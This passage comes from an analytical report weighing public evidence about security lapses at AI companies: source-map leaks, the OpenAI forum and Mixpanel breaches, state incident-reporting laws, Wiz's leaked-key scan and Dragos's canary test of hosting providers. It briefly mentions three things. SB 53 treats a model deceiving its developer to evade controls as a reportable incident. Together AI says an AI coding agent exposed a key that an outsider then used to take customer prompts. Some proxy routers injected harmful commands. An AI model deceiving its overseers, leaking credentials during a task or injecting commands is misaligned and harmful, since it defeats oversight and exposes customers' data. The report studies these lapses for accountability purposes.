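Some developers at first blamed a known bug in Bun, the program with which Anthropic builds Claude Code. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, replied that the bug was in a part of Bun that Claude Code does not use (quoted in AkitaOnRails, 2026). Cherny said the cause was a manual step in Anthropic's own release process, and ITPro took its title from his comment, *‘There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated’*. He added that such a mistake is never one person's fault, and results from "the process, the culture, or the infra".

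Paz suspected that somebody had taken a shortcut around the normal safeguards, but Anthropic denied this to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*. The denial protects the employee but does not flatter the company. The safeguards might still have been good if someone had skipped them, but if Anthropic is right, they were in use and let half a million lines of private code through.

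A suitable safeguard would have taken little effort. InfoQ lists three options: developers can set npm to leave out all source maps, give it a list of the only files it may include, or run a command that shows a package's contents before publishing. An automatic check that blocks any package containing a source map would have stopped this release regardless of what the person publishing it forgot.

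Cherny's remedy went partly in that direction, as he said the team had improved its automation and planned more. *What Claude Code's Leak Revealed About AI Engineering*, by the software agency NineTwoThree, quotes him as saying that the answer to an incident is to find ways of going faster "rather than introducing more process", in this case through automation and having Claude check the results. The agency took this as proof of a culture that puts speed first. That reading is a bit harsh, because most safety engineers would recommend replacing a manual step with an automatic one. Relying on Claude's judgment alone would be more worrying, since a fixed rule against source maps is simpler and more predictable than a model's assessment of a package.

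### The earlier leak of February 2025

The 2026 source map leak is stronger evidence because a similar leak had happened before. Nolan wrote that an early version of Claude Code had exposed its original code in a similar way in February 2025, and that Anthropic removed the software and took the code down. Axios called the 2026 leak the second in just over a year. CodePawl adds that the earlier leak also came from source maps in the npm package, and that one developer recovered the code from his text editor's undo history after Anthropic had deleted it.

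Two leaks are well supported, but reports of a third are unconfirmed. CodePawl lists one in about September 2025 without giving a source, and InfoQ says only that the March 2026 leak was "reportedly" the third.

The two leaks came from the same release process, so they are not independent evidence, but the first showed Anthropic where the weakness was. After that, the company only had to fix a known problem, yet thirteen months later the release process still depended on a person getting a manual step right. Anthropic had either cleaned up after the first leak without removing its cause, or removed the cause and let it return.

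The number of releases also matters. If a manual step goes right 99 times in 100, a team that publishes 100 versions a year should expect about one failure a year. Claude Code's version number suggests that Anthropic publishes often, so even two failures are compatible with a team that usually gets the step right. With releases this frequent, even a rare mistake will happen regularly unless an automatic check catches it.

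### How the cases compare

| Exposure | Time open | Warning the company missed | Similar faults | Repair after the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft storage link | Almost three years | A scanner's alert, and the renewal in 2021 | Other SAS tokens with excessive access, around PC Manager | Two days |
| DeepSeek database | Unknown | None known | None known | Under an hour, according to Wiz |
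| Anthropic website files | Unknown | None known | None known | Same day |
| Claude Code source map | Probably a day or less | The February 2025 leak | February 2025, with a third leak unconfirmed | Prompt withdrawal, but copies remain |

The companies differed least in how quickly they fixed the problems. All of them acted within two days, but the fixes mostly involved changing a setting, cancelling a link or withdrawing a package, and the people who reported the problems were about to publish them. A fast response shows that someone reads the security mailbox and has the authority to act, but it is weak evidence that the company would have found the problem on its own.

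How long an exposure lasted is more informative, though luck affects it. People notice a source map in a popular package almost immediately, while a link on a research page can go unnoticed for years. Claude Code's exposure was therefore short more because the product is well known than because Anthropic was vigilant, and it did more irreversible damage in hours than Microsoft's link is known to have done in three years.

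Missed warnings and recurrence are the most informative measures, because they show what a company did once it had the information. Microsoft and Anthropic look worse than DeepSeek on these measures, but partly because more is known about them. Microsoft voluntarily disclosed that it had dismissed an alert, and a company with no scanner has no alerts to dismiss. DeepSeek's blanks in the table may mean that it had no such lapses or that none were reported. Detection bias also affects the comparison, since researchers chose to examine DeepSeek because it was suddenly famous.

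The cases also differ in how many things had to go wrong. At DeepSeek, one missing control was enough. At Anthropic, one default setting exposed any website files that staff forgot to protect. At Microsoft, a scanner that served as a second layer of protection also failed. Apple, which is known for secrecy, has made similar mistakes. Nolan recalls that in late 2025 it released a redesigned App Store website with debugging files left on, so anyone with a browser could read the site's code. If even Apple publishes its code by accident, one such leak is weak evidence of poor operational rigor, with a likelihood ratio not far above 1. A leak that repeats after a clear warning should have a higher ratio, though nobody has measured how much higher.

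### What the finders could see

Wiz sells tools for finding the kinds of exposure it reported. Its post on Microsoft includes instructions for detecting SAS tokens with its product, and both posts end with an invitation to book a demonstration. It gains customers by making cloud mistakes look common and alarming. LayerX, where Paz works, is also a security company. These interests are a reason to be careful with general claims, such as Wiz's view that AI companies adopt new tools faster than they secure them, but they matter less for specific facts that someone else confirmed. Microsoft confirmed the link, the excessive access it gave, the dates of the report and repair, and the two backups, but gave no figures for the volume of data or the number of messages.

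Wiz now belongs to Google, a competitor of all three companies. Google announced on 18 March 2025 that it had agreed to buy Wiz for $32 billion (Google, 2025) and completed the purchase on 11 March 2026 (Google, 2026). Wiz was independent when it examined Microsoft and DeepSeek, so the sale does not cast doubt on those reports. Readers of any later Wiz report on one of Google's rivals would have reason to ask whether Wiz examines Google as closely.

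These discoveries are also limited evidence about how the companies protect higher-stakes assets, because outsiders search only what they can reach from the internet. All four exposures were in peripheral places: a research download page, a log database, a blog and a program that runs on customers' computers. The separate-controls explanation predicts that pattern, but outsiders would mostly find peripheral lapses whichever explanation is right, because no company deliberately puts its most valuable weights where they can reach them.

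The better test would be whether the passwords at Microsoft or the keys at DeepSeek opened anything more important. Researchers who follow the rules cannot check this, so only the company or an intruder could find out. In comments that Trend Micro published, Microsoft told researchers that using a token or credential to reach other people's data breaks the rules of its bug bounty programme. Wiz likewise stopped after listing DeepSeek's tables.

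## Breaches known through the press and suppliers

Researchers who scan the internet can find an open database, but they can't detect an intruder reading a company's internal messages. The public learns of such a breach only if the company or a supplier announces it, or someone who knows about it talks to a reporter. In early 2023, a hacker stole details of OpenAI's research, and the company did not announce the breach publicly. But when a hacker took details about its users from a supplier in November 2025, OpenAI published an account the day after it received a copy of the stolen data.

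### The break-in of early 2023

The New York Times revealed the earlier breach on 4 July 2024, more than a year after it happened. The Star's syndicated copy, *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*, attributes the details to two people who knew about the incident and spoke anonymously. They said a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and taken details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI.

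OpenAI's executives told employees about the breach at an all-hands meeting in April 2023. According to the same two people, the executives decided not to tell the public because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. They also did not think the theft endangered national security, since as far as they knew the hacker was a private person without links to any foreign state. The company did not report the breach to the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

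Other outlets repeated the Times story without adding evidence. SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI* presented the executives' reasons as OpenAI's own claims, although the Times got them from the two unnamed people. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) summarised the Times article without mentioning that its sources were anonymous.

The Times article doesn't explain how the hacker got in, how long the access lasted or how OpenAI noticed. These details matter most for judging operational rigor. For example, a password reused from another website would reflect worse on the company than a previously unknown flaw in messaging software. The public knows what the company decided about the forum breach but not what fault allowed it. OpenAI's account of the caching bug did explain the fault, though it left out some of its decisions.

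If the two people were right about how far the hacker got, someone entered an outer system without reaching the core. This gives the separate-controls explanation only limited support, because nobody has said whether the hacker tried to go further. Employees' discussions of new technology on the forum were also a higher-stakes asset, because they could contain research secrets. The breach is therefore consistent with good protection for model weights and poor protection for research secrets.

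### How good the reasons for silence were

OpenAI's first reason, that no customer or partner information was involved, fairly explains why it didn't warn customers, who had lost nothing and could have done nothing to protect themselves. It also fits what OpenAI did that March, when it published an account of the caching bug within days of the bug exposing subscribers' payment details. But a company that announces a breach only when other people's data is lost will never announce that its research was stolen.

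OpenAI's reason for not calling the FBI, that the intruder had no known ties to a government, is weaker. The intruder may have had ties OpenAI didn't know about, and the FBI is better able to trace an intruder than a company of OpenAI's size was at the time. A private individual can also sell stolen information to a government or a rival.

The executives believed the hacker was a private individual. A private individual working alone would probably belong to one of the two weakest classes in RAND's table of attackers, and if such a person could read the forum, its defences were poor. If the hacker was more capable, the defences may have been better, but the executives had less reason to rule out a threat to national security.

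To OpenAI's credit, its executives told their staff, which gave employees a chance to be more careful and also made it much more likely that the story would get out. The executives may also have been right that the stolen details were not dangerous. In June 2024, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told the Times that it would probably not be hugely harmful if someone else owned her company's latest technology. The OpenAI employees who worried about the breach feared that China or another adversary could steal technology that was then mostly a tool for work and research but might eventually endanger national security.

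### Aschenbrenner's memo and dismissal

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, wrote a memo calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key research secrets. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarises the account he gave in a June 2024 podcast interview. He said he first showed the memo to a few colleagues and a couple of senior managers, most of whom found it helpful. A few weeks later, OpenAI had what he called a major security incident, and he sent the memo to a couple of board members. He said the company's leaders were very unhappy about this and that human resources gave him an official warning.

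The Times took the incident he mentioned to be the forum breach. It reported that Aschenbrenner sent the memo after the breach, which is consistent with his own account if he wrote it before the breach and sent it to the board afterwards.

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in spring 2024, and the two sides disagree about why. Citing one unnamed person, Woo and Palazzolo reported in The Information that OpenAI had fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. They wrote that it wasn't clear what the two had leaked. Morris later wrote that the alleged leak was to journalists.

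Aschenbrenner, however, said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about future safety and security measures, which he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback after removing a reference to a future computing cluster. OpenAI objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028, but he said that timeline was already public. He also said the company told him it would have only given him a warning if he had not written the security memo.

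OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told the Times that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation". OpenAI did not respond to Transformer's request for comment. SecurityWeek thought the memo was the more likely cause, but offered no further evidence.

Aschenbrenner's account is more detailed, and he admits to sharing the document. But he has an obvious interest in people believing he was fired for a warning rather than a leak, and OpenAI has the opposite interest. The public evidence doesn't settle which of them is right.

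The alleged warning from human resources may be more relevant to operational rigor than Aschenbrenner's firing. If OpenAI reprimanded an employee for taking a security concern to the board, other employees would have learned to keep such concerns to themselves. The company would then have lost the chance to act on them, much as Microsoft did when its scanner's alert was dismissed. The claim about the warning also rests on Aschenbrenner's word.

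The memo is unusual evidence because an insider directly assessed how well OpenAI protected its model weights and research secrets, whereas most lapses concern peripheral systems. But the published accounts give only his conclusion and not the weaknesses he based it on, so outsiders cannot tell whether he meant that OpenAI had failed to take basic precautions or only that it could not withstand an attack by a major state.

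### The Mixpanel breach

Mixpanel sells software that records how people use a website. OpenAI used it on the site where developers manage their access to the API, which lets other companies' programs use OpenAI's models. In November 2025 hackers got into some of Mixpanel's systems by sending a phishing text message, which tricks the recipient into giving away access.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
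| 8 or 9 November 2025 | Mixpanel detected the intrusion |
| 25 November | Mixpanel gave OpenAI the affected dataset |
| 26 November | OpenAI published its account |
| 27 November | Mixpanel disclosed the breach |
| 19 December | OpenAI corrected its description of who was affected |

OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) dates the detection to 9 November, but SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users’ account data* (2025) dates it to 8 November. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI User Data Exposed in Mixpanel Hack* also gives 8 November, attributing the date to Mixpanel.

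The hackers exported a file that may have included users' names, email addresses, approximate locations, browsers and operating systems, the websites that had referred them, and their account or organisation IDs. OpenAI said that no chats, passwords, API keys or payment details were exposed. It warned users about phishing, because someone who knows a developer's name, employer and account ID can write a convincing message, and the developer might respond by giving away a password or an API key.

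Mixpanel took more than two weeks to give OpenAI the dataset, and OpenAI published its account just a day later. But OpenAI didn't say when Mixpanel had first told it about the investigation, so the time between that notice and OpenAI's disclosure is unknown. It also didn't say how many users were affected. Its original post mentioned only API users. More than three weeks later, it added that the breach had also affected some ChatGPT users who had sent requests to the help centre or logged in to the developers' site. OpenAI said it had notified all of these users at the same time as the API users.

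The Mixpanel breach shows little about how OpenAI protects its own servers because, as OpenAI correctly wrote, it "was not a breach of OpenAI's systems". But OpenAI chose the supplier and decided what to send it. A company can usually measure how people use a web page without giving the measuring service their names and email addresses. Afterwards OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel, extended its security reviews to other suppliers and raised its requirements for all of them. Suppliers can also expose higher-stakes assets, and outsiders reportedly reached Anthropic's restricted model Mythos through one.

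OpenAI announced the theft of Mixpanel's file but not the theft of its own research discussions, which were probably worth much more to a rival laboratory or a foreign state. Its decision to disclose depended on whose data the hackers had taken, and the law encourages this. Breach laws, like the European one that applied to the caching bug, mostly concern personal data, so a theft of research discussions may not trigger any duty to report. OpenAI also had to write to the people in Mixpanel's file, any of whom could have made the news public.

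### Whether OpenAI would have to report the forum breach today

Since 2023, lawmakers in California and New York have written rules on incidents at AI developers, and the European Commission has published a code of practice that covers such incidents. On a plain reading, none of these covers the forum breach, although rules about dangers from the models themselves might be expected to cover stolen research that privacy laws do not.

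California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The act defines four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one of three specified ways
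- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The forum breach fits none of these. The hacker took discussions rather than weights, no model was out of control or deceiving anyone, and nobody was hurt. Even if the stolen ideas had been worth billions of dollars to OpenAI, their theft would not count as harm from a catastrophic risk, because a model must cause the damage, for example by carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision.

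The first definition also leaves out most of the thefts that a regulator would want to know about. If someone copied a model's weights, the developer would have a duty to report it under this part of the act only once the theft had led to an injury, and the developer might never learn of the connection.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, uses the same four definitions and gives developers 72 hours to report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary from the law firm Wiley.

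An earlier version of the bill, published by the New York State Senate, was broader. It covered the theft or inadvertent release of model weights and any unauthorised access to them, whether or not anyone was injured, provided that the incident was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. On the same condition, it also covered "the critical failure of any technical or administrative controls". The forum breach was arguably such a failure, but it would have been hard to prove that stolen discussions increased the risk of critical harm. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* recounts that the governor reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's law, and that the sponsor, Alex Bores, agreed to a compromise that adopted much of the Californian text.

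The European code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to covering a theft that injures nobody. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers who sign the code agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, within five days of learning that their model was involved. The code counts the theft of model weights as such a breach and does not require an injury. But it applies only when the model's involvement led "directly or indirectly" to the breach, and nothing published about the forum breach suggests that one of OpenAI's models helped the hacker. Arguing that a theft of discussions about a model indirectly involves the model would stretch the wording. In *EU AI Act*, the law firm Latham & Watkins lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions that the code leaves unanswered.

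| Rules | Status in October 2026 | Report to | Deadline | Forum breach | Theft of weights that injures nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No | No |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | AI Office | 5 days | Probably not | Probably yes |

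SB 53 might have helped Aschenbrenner more than it would have helped the public. It forbids large developers to retaliate against certain employees who warn of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers warnings to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or someone in the company with authority over the employee. If an employee shows that a protected warning contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

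He might not have qualified for protection. The act covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and a memo about weak security in general might not describe a specific enough danger. The act also would not have protected him for sharing a document with outside researchers, and it does not protect employees who go to a newspaper, which is how the forum breach became public.

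### What the public record leaves out

A company's silence is stronger evidence against some kinds of breach than others. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of companies suffer a particular kind of breach in a given year. If companies disclose 90% of these breaches, as they might with those involving customer data, the chance that a silent company had one is only about 4%. If they disclose 10%, as they might when research secrets are exposed, the chance is still about 28%, so silence is almost no reassurance.

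Undisclosed breaches also distort any comparison between companies:

published breaches = actual breaches × share noticed × share disclosed

Suppose one company suffered 12 thefts, noticed six and disclosed two, while another suffered four and noticed and disclosed them all. A count of public incidents would make the second company look twice as bad, although it had suffered a third as many thefts and was better at noticing them.

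Press reports of breaches will also over-represent companies that are frank with their employees and companies whose employees are unhappy. The forum breach became public after OpenAI had told its staff, some of whom were already worried about security, and about a month after Aschenbrenner had alluded to it in an interview. A breach known only to a few loyal executives would probably have stayed secret.

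Another OpenAI lapse came out in the week of the Times report, without help from an inside source. An engineer pointed out that ChatGPT's Mac app was storing conversations without encryption, and OpenAI soon fixed it.

The new laws will not fill the gap. California and New York both exempt incident reports from public-records requests. CalMatters (2025) noted that California's legislators and governor may see the reports, but possibly without details that companies call trade secrets. California will publish anonymised totals each year from 2027, and New York from 2028. Both states define incidents so narrowly that their totals could correctly be zero in a year when intruders stole research secrets from every large developer, or copied a model's weights without yet hurting anyone.

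## Systematic tests of how AI companies handle secrets and data

The number of published lapses at AI companies doesn't give a rate, which requires a denominator such as the number of companies examined, including those where researchers found nothing. Researchers who find a company's systems in order rarely publish that result, and many lapses stay undiscovered or unpublished. Researchers also often pick companies in the news, as Wiz did with DeepSeek, and large companies have more code, storage and staff among which to find a mistake.

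This detection bias can hide a real difference between companies or make one appear where none exists. In a hypothetical example, two companies are equally careful, and one in five outside examinations of either company finds a new lapse. Outsiders examine the famous company 50 times a year and the obscure one five times. The public then learns of ten lapses at the famous company and one at the obscure one. Dividing lapses by examinations gives the same rate of 0.2 for both, but hardly anyone knows how many examinations there were.

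A better test chooses the companies first, examines them all the same way and reports how many passed. Wiz did roughly this in 2025 when it searched for leaked keys at leading private AI companies. In 2026 the industrial-security company Dragos tested companies that run AI models for others by sending them fake secrets and watching whether anyone used the secrets.

### Wiz's scan for leaked keys

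For Wiz's *Exposure Report*, researchers examined the companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI companies, except the few with no presence on GitHub. They found at least one verified secret at 65% of them, or about 30 companies. Secret scanners normally mark a key as "verified" after testing that it works. SecureWorld's *Two-Thirds of Leading AI Companies Leaking Secrets on GitHub, Report Finds* (2025) names the researchers as Shay Berkovich and Rami McCarthy.

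Programmers often paste a key into their code to make a program run. If they delete it later, the old version usually stays in the project's history, where anyone can read it if the project is public. Wiz searched these histories, along with deleted copies of projects, logs from automated jobs and short published snippets of code. It also searched the personal accounts of people it had identified as employees, and looked for types of key that ordinary scanners miss, including many from AI services. One company had leaked a secret even though it had no public projects and only 14 members on GitHub.

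Wiz's scan found no leaks at one company with 60 public projects and 28 members, and Wiz thought the most likely reason was that the company managed its secrets well. This contradicted Wiz's starting hypothesis that any AI company with enough material on GitHub "DEFINITELY has exposed secrets".

The most serious finding was at a company that did not allow Wiz to name it. A key in a deleted copy of a project gave access to about 1,000 private models on Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share models. Other keys, belonging to the company's employees, exposed the training data for many private models. Files on Hugging Face normally include a model's weights, so a very ordinary mistake probably exposed a higher-stakes asset. At that company, at least, no separate controls protected the models from someone with the leaked key. Wiz didn't say how capable the models were, though, and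 a company can easily accumulate 1,000 small experimental models.

Wiz mentions that Anthropic is on the Forbes list but doesn't say whether it was among the companies with a leak. The list also excludes publicly traded companies, including Microsoft, Meta and Google, which had by then agreed to buy Wiz. Separately, Krebs on Security (2025) reported the same mistake at a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable models). A technical staff member at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had exposed a key to its programming interface on GitHub. The story concerned models that appeared to be custom-made for internal data from Musk's companies, including SpaceX and Tesla.

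### How companies answered the warnings

Almost half of Wiz's notifications either never reached the company or got no reply, and many companies had no official channel for receiving them. Wiz counted undelivered and unanswered messages together, so its figure doesn't show how many companies read a warning and ignored it. Microsoft, DeepSeek and Anthropic had all acted within two days, but publicity was imminent, so these well-known cases probably make AI companies look more responsive than they usually are.

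302.ai, a Hong Kong company's service that gives customers access to many developers' models through one account, was much slower. Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* reports that the outlet's researchers found 17.6 million files belonging to 302.ai customers, about 23 terabytes, in a Microsoft Azure storage account that anyone could open. The files included more than 144,000 chat logs, some with home addresses and birth dates. The researchers discovered the exposed data on 2 August 2026, first notified the company on 11 August and found the account closed to the public on 8 September, four weeks after that notice.

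### How much one leaked key reveals

A leaked key is limited evidence about a company, because Wiz's 65% rate means that most companies have leaked one. In the invented example at the start, 20 out of every 100 companies guard their core assets badly. At Wiz's rate, 65 of those 100 would have leaked a key. Even if the 65 included all 20 bad companies, they would also include 45 of the 80 good ones, or 56%. The likelihood ratio would then be 100% divided by 56%, or about 1.8, and a leak would raise the probability of bad protection from 20% to at most 31%.

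The ratio could reach 9 only if more than 60% of the companies guarded their core assets badly. Nobody knows the actual share, so it could be that high. But if it is, a reader would have reason to worry about every company on the list before seeing any leak.

Differences in company size also make it hard to interpret a yes-or-no result for whether each company had a leak. If each employee independently has a 1% chance of leaking a key, a company with 14 employees has a 13% chance of at least one leak, while a company with 100 equally careful employees has a 63% chance. A rate per employee or per project would allow a fairer comparison, but Wiz didn't publish one.

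The access a leaked key gives should be more informative than the fact that it leaked. Leaking the key to 1,000 private models reflects worse on a company than leaking a key to a trial account, although either leak adds one company to the 65%.

### Whether AI companies are worse than other software companies

According to SecureWorld, Berkovich and McCarthy blamed the leaks on rapid development outpacing security. But Wiz scanned no comparison group, so they could not show that AI companies leak more than other software developers.

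Other evidence shows that leaked keys are common but doesn't give a rate comparable to the 65%. GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for secrets, has seen keys to AI services leak from companies "of all sizes and sectors", including marketing firms. ITPro reported that researchers at Truffle Security found 11,908 working secrets in an archive of 2.67 billion web pages. That is between four and five per million pages, but it can't be converted into a share of companies because the pages may be spread unevenly across them.

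None of these figures shows whether AI companies are worse than other software companies. A fair comparison would require using the same tool to scan software start-ups of similar age and size that don't work on AI. Even that might be biased, because Wiz had tuned its tool to find keys for AI services, which AI companies use more.

### The Dragos experiment

A prompt often passes through several companies before it reaches a model. Many developers let other companies host their models, so a customer can choose among hosting providers. A router such as OpenRouter offers one account for all of them and forwards each request to a provider. Some providers are resellers, which pass the request on again. Every company on the route can read the prompt, which may contain source code, business plans or passwords.

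*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026), published on 19 November, reports a test of where prompts end up. HD Moore is the chief research officer of Dragos and the creator of Metasploit, a popular tool for testing whether a system can be broken into. His team sent nearly two million prompts between July and November, using a method similar to marking banknotes so they can be traced.

1. The team created a canary, a fake secret that nobody had a legitimate reason to use. It could be a web link, a password or a working key to an empty account at AWS, Amazon's cloud service.
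2. The team put the canary into one request and sent it to one provider.
3. It then watched for anyone opening the link or trying the key.
4. If someone did, the team knew that they had seen that prompt, and could look up which route it had taken.

Each canary existed in only one prompt, so a false alarm was very unlikely. But the method would miss an intruder who read the prompts for business plans and didn't use the keys, so it may undercount intrusions.

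The canaries revealed signs of compromise at at least three hosting providers. According to Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, the earliest breach dated from mid-July, and none of the three providers knew of its breach until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, attackers copied every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred AWS keys. They tried some of the keys within hours and made tens of thousands of calls to AWS with them. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, adds that the attackers checked whether the keys opened stored files and passwords, and tried to enable AI models in the accounts.

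The keys were for empty accounts, but the same providers were handling real customers' requests at the time. Dragos thought the attackers had almost certainly copied those requests too.

UA.News also reports that the provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before any model ran, so Moore concluded that the attackers were copying data where requests entered the provider's systems. An intruder there could read customers' prompts without reaching the model weights. The breach is therefore strong evidence about how these providers protected customer data, but weak evidence about how well a developer protects an unpublished model.

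None of the three providers had noticed an intruder, which is perhaps the most worrying result for operational rigor. It is also slightly misleading, because a provider that notices an intruder will usually remove them, making the canaries less likely to catch anything. The experiment was therefore better at finding breaches that providers had missed than at measuring how often they miss them.

### Why "zero retention" failed

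Many providers offer zero data retention, a setting under which they promise not to keep a customer's prompts or the model's replies. It does not protect against an intruder who copies prompts as they arrive. It can also fail without a break-in if a company that handles the data along the way keeps it anyway or forwards it to one that does.

Moore's team found evidence of both. It tested resellers by sending identical requests for the same model through each and checking which routes led to someone using the canaries. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* explains that several resellers on one marketplace could read and keep customers' prompts using the marketplace's standard logging tools, without exploiting any flaw. According to Moore, a privacy flag binds only the first service that receives a request.

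The team also recorded visits to its secret links from the systems of a Chinese AI developer, which Root.cz's *Výzkumník posílal AI přihlašovací informace a pak kontroloval jejich zneužití* names as MiniMax. According to UA.News, visits followed more than half of the requests sent to the developer's models between July and October, and about two-thirds of those marked for zero retention or no data collection. The setting therefore did not visibly reduce visits, and the higher share may only mean that the marked requests took different routes.

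Late visits to a link are better evidence that someone stored the prompt than immediate visits, which could come from software following the link automatically while processing the request. Techno-Science describes a link that someone in China opened 24 days after the team sent it, and that several other devices opened afterward. Cybernews mentions visits months later, and one link that turned up in a company's internal chat in China.

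### What the providers admitted

On 22 November, OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that the company had removed three providers and withdrawn the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, the addresses where it sends requests for a given model at a given provider. It withdrew some labels only as a precaution. OpenRouter said the tests had shown no breach of its own systems and it would adapt Dragos's method for regular checks.

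Three providers published explanations, which ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* summarises.

| Provider | What it said happened | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent exposed a key on GitHub, and an outsider used it to download stored samples of prompts | Prompts from June and July |
| Phala | An attacker broke into a server that was handling requests from OpenRouter | 21 to 22 October, possibly until 8 November |
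| Novita | A routing misconfiguration sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax itself | 28 May to 11 November |

Together AI's explanation connects the two tests, because its leaked key was the kind of secret that Wiz had counted a year earlier. This time, an outsider used the key to take customers' data. Novita's explanation supports Moore's finding that requests were reaching a Chinese developer. Novita's error lasted more than five months.

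ENTER.CO reported that these were the three providers OpenRouter had removed, but Network Security Magazine reported in *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos had named them. OpenRouter lists the three explanations without connecting them to the removals. It also says that some affected providers have not posted publicly, so counting public statements would understate the number affected.

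### Which companies the experiment covered

The experiment covered hosting providers, resellers and the routes between them. MiniMax is the only model developer named in these accounts in connection with the leaks, and the evidence concerns what it did with data it received, not a break-in. Constantin and Cybernews don't report any leak at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, but they don't say whether Moore's team tested those companies, so the experiment isn't evidence for or against them.

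The right denominator for judging companies is also the total number of providers, not the two million prompts. Three compromised providers out of ten would suggest an industry in serious trouble, while three out of 100 would be less surprising. The published accounts give no total, and one may be hard to establish. Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap* reports that the team mapped roughly 2,000 routes, and that hundreds of them included a system the team could not identify.

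ThreatCluster's *Malicious LLM Proxy Routers Compromise AI Security* summarises a test of 28 paid and 400 free LLM routers, in which 17, or about 4%, accessed planted AWS keys. According to the summary, 28 routers were malicious in all, including nine that injected harmful commands. Most of the routers tested were free, and the operators of free services may be less scrupulous than the companies that large customers use.

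Moore recommends that customers run models themselves or buy directly from a major provider. Buying directly reduces the number of companies that can read a prompt, which is a good reason to do it even if the major providers are no more careful than the rest.

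## Studies of whether small faults predict large failures

Wiz's scan showed how many AI companies had leaked a key, but Wiz did not track which of them later lost something more serious. Such a study would need many companies and many losses, but there are few AI developers. Computer scientists and insurers have done such studies of organisations in general, by recording faults visible from the internet and checking which organisations then had a breach. Safety researchers have argued over much the same question in factories, refineries and hospitals since the 1930s.

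### Forecasting breaches from outside

In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, Liu, Sarabi and colleagues (2015) tried to forecast which organisations would suffer a security incident. They collected 258 measurements of each organisation without its help.

| Kind of feature | Number | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Misconfigurations | 5 | How common each of five known faults is, such as mail servers that forward messages for anyone |
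| Daily malicious activity | 180 | How many of the organisation's internet addresses were on blacklists for spam, phishing or scanning, on each of 60 days |
| Patterns in that activity | 72 | How severe, long and frequent the good and bad periods were |
| Size | 1 | How many internet addresses the organisation has |

The blacklists contain internet addresses that monitoring systems have detected sending spam, hosting fake websites or probing other networks. A company's addresses are usually listed because someone has infected its computers. Much of the forecast therefore uses small break-ins, as well as careless settings, to predict larger break-ins.

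The team took its data on larger incidents from more than 1,000 reports in three public databases, covering mid-2013 to the end of 2014. They left out physical theft and deliberate misuse by employees.

1. The team put the incidents in order of date and set aside the later half for testing.
2. For each earlier incident, they gave a computer program the victim's features from before the month of the incident. They also gave it the features of a similar number of randomly chosen organisations with no reported incident.
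3. The program, a random forest, built many decision trees from different samples of the data and combined their answers into a risk score for each organisation.
4. The team ran the program on the later victims and on a much larger sample of other organisations, and flagged every organisation whose score exceeded a chosen threshold.

The program was trained on earlier incidents and tested only on later ones. With all three databases combined, it flagged 90% of the organisations that went on to have an incident (the true-positive rate) and 10% of those that did not (the false-positive rate). At another threshold, the rates were 88% and 4%, respectively. The results were similar when the team forecast up to a year ahead instead of a month.

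The likelihood ratio is 9 (90% divided by 10%), so a flag is nine times as common among future victims as among other organisations. This equals the stronger of the two invented ratios at the start, so evidence of this strength exists for ordinary breaches.

### What a flag means when breaches are rare

Even with a ratio of 9, most flags are false alarms, because most organisations have no breach in a given year. Suppose the program examines 10,000 organisations and 1% of them will be breached. It flags 90 of the 100 future victims, but also 990 of the other 9,900. Only 90 of the 1,080 flagged organisations, or about 8%, will have a breach.

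| Base rate | Future victims flagged | Others flagged | Share of flagged organisations that are breached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 of 100 | 990 of 9,900 | 8% |
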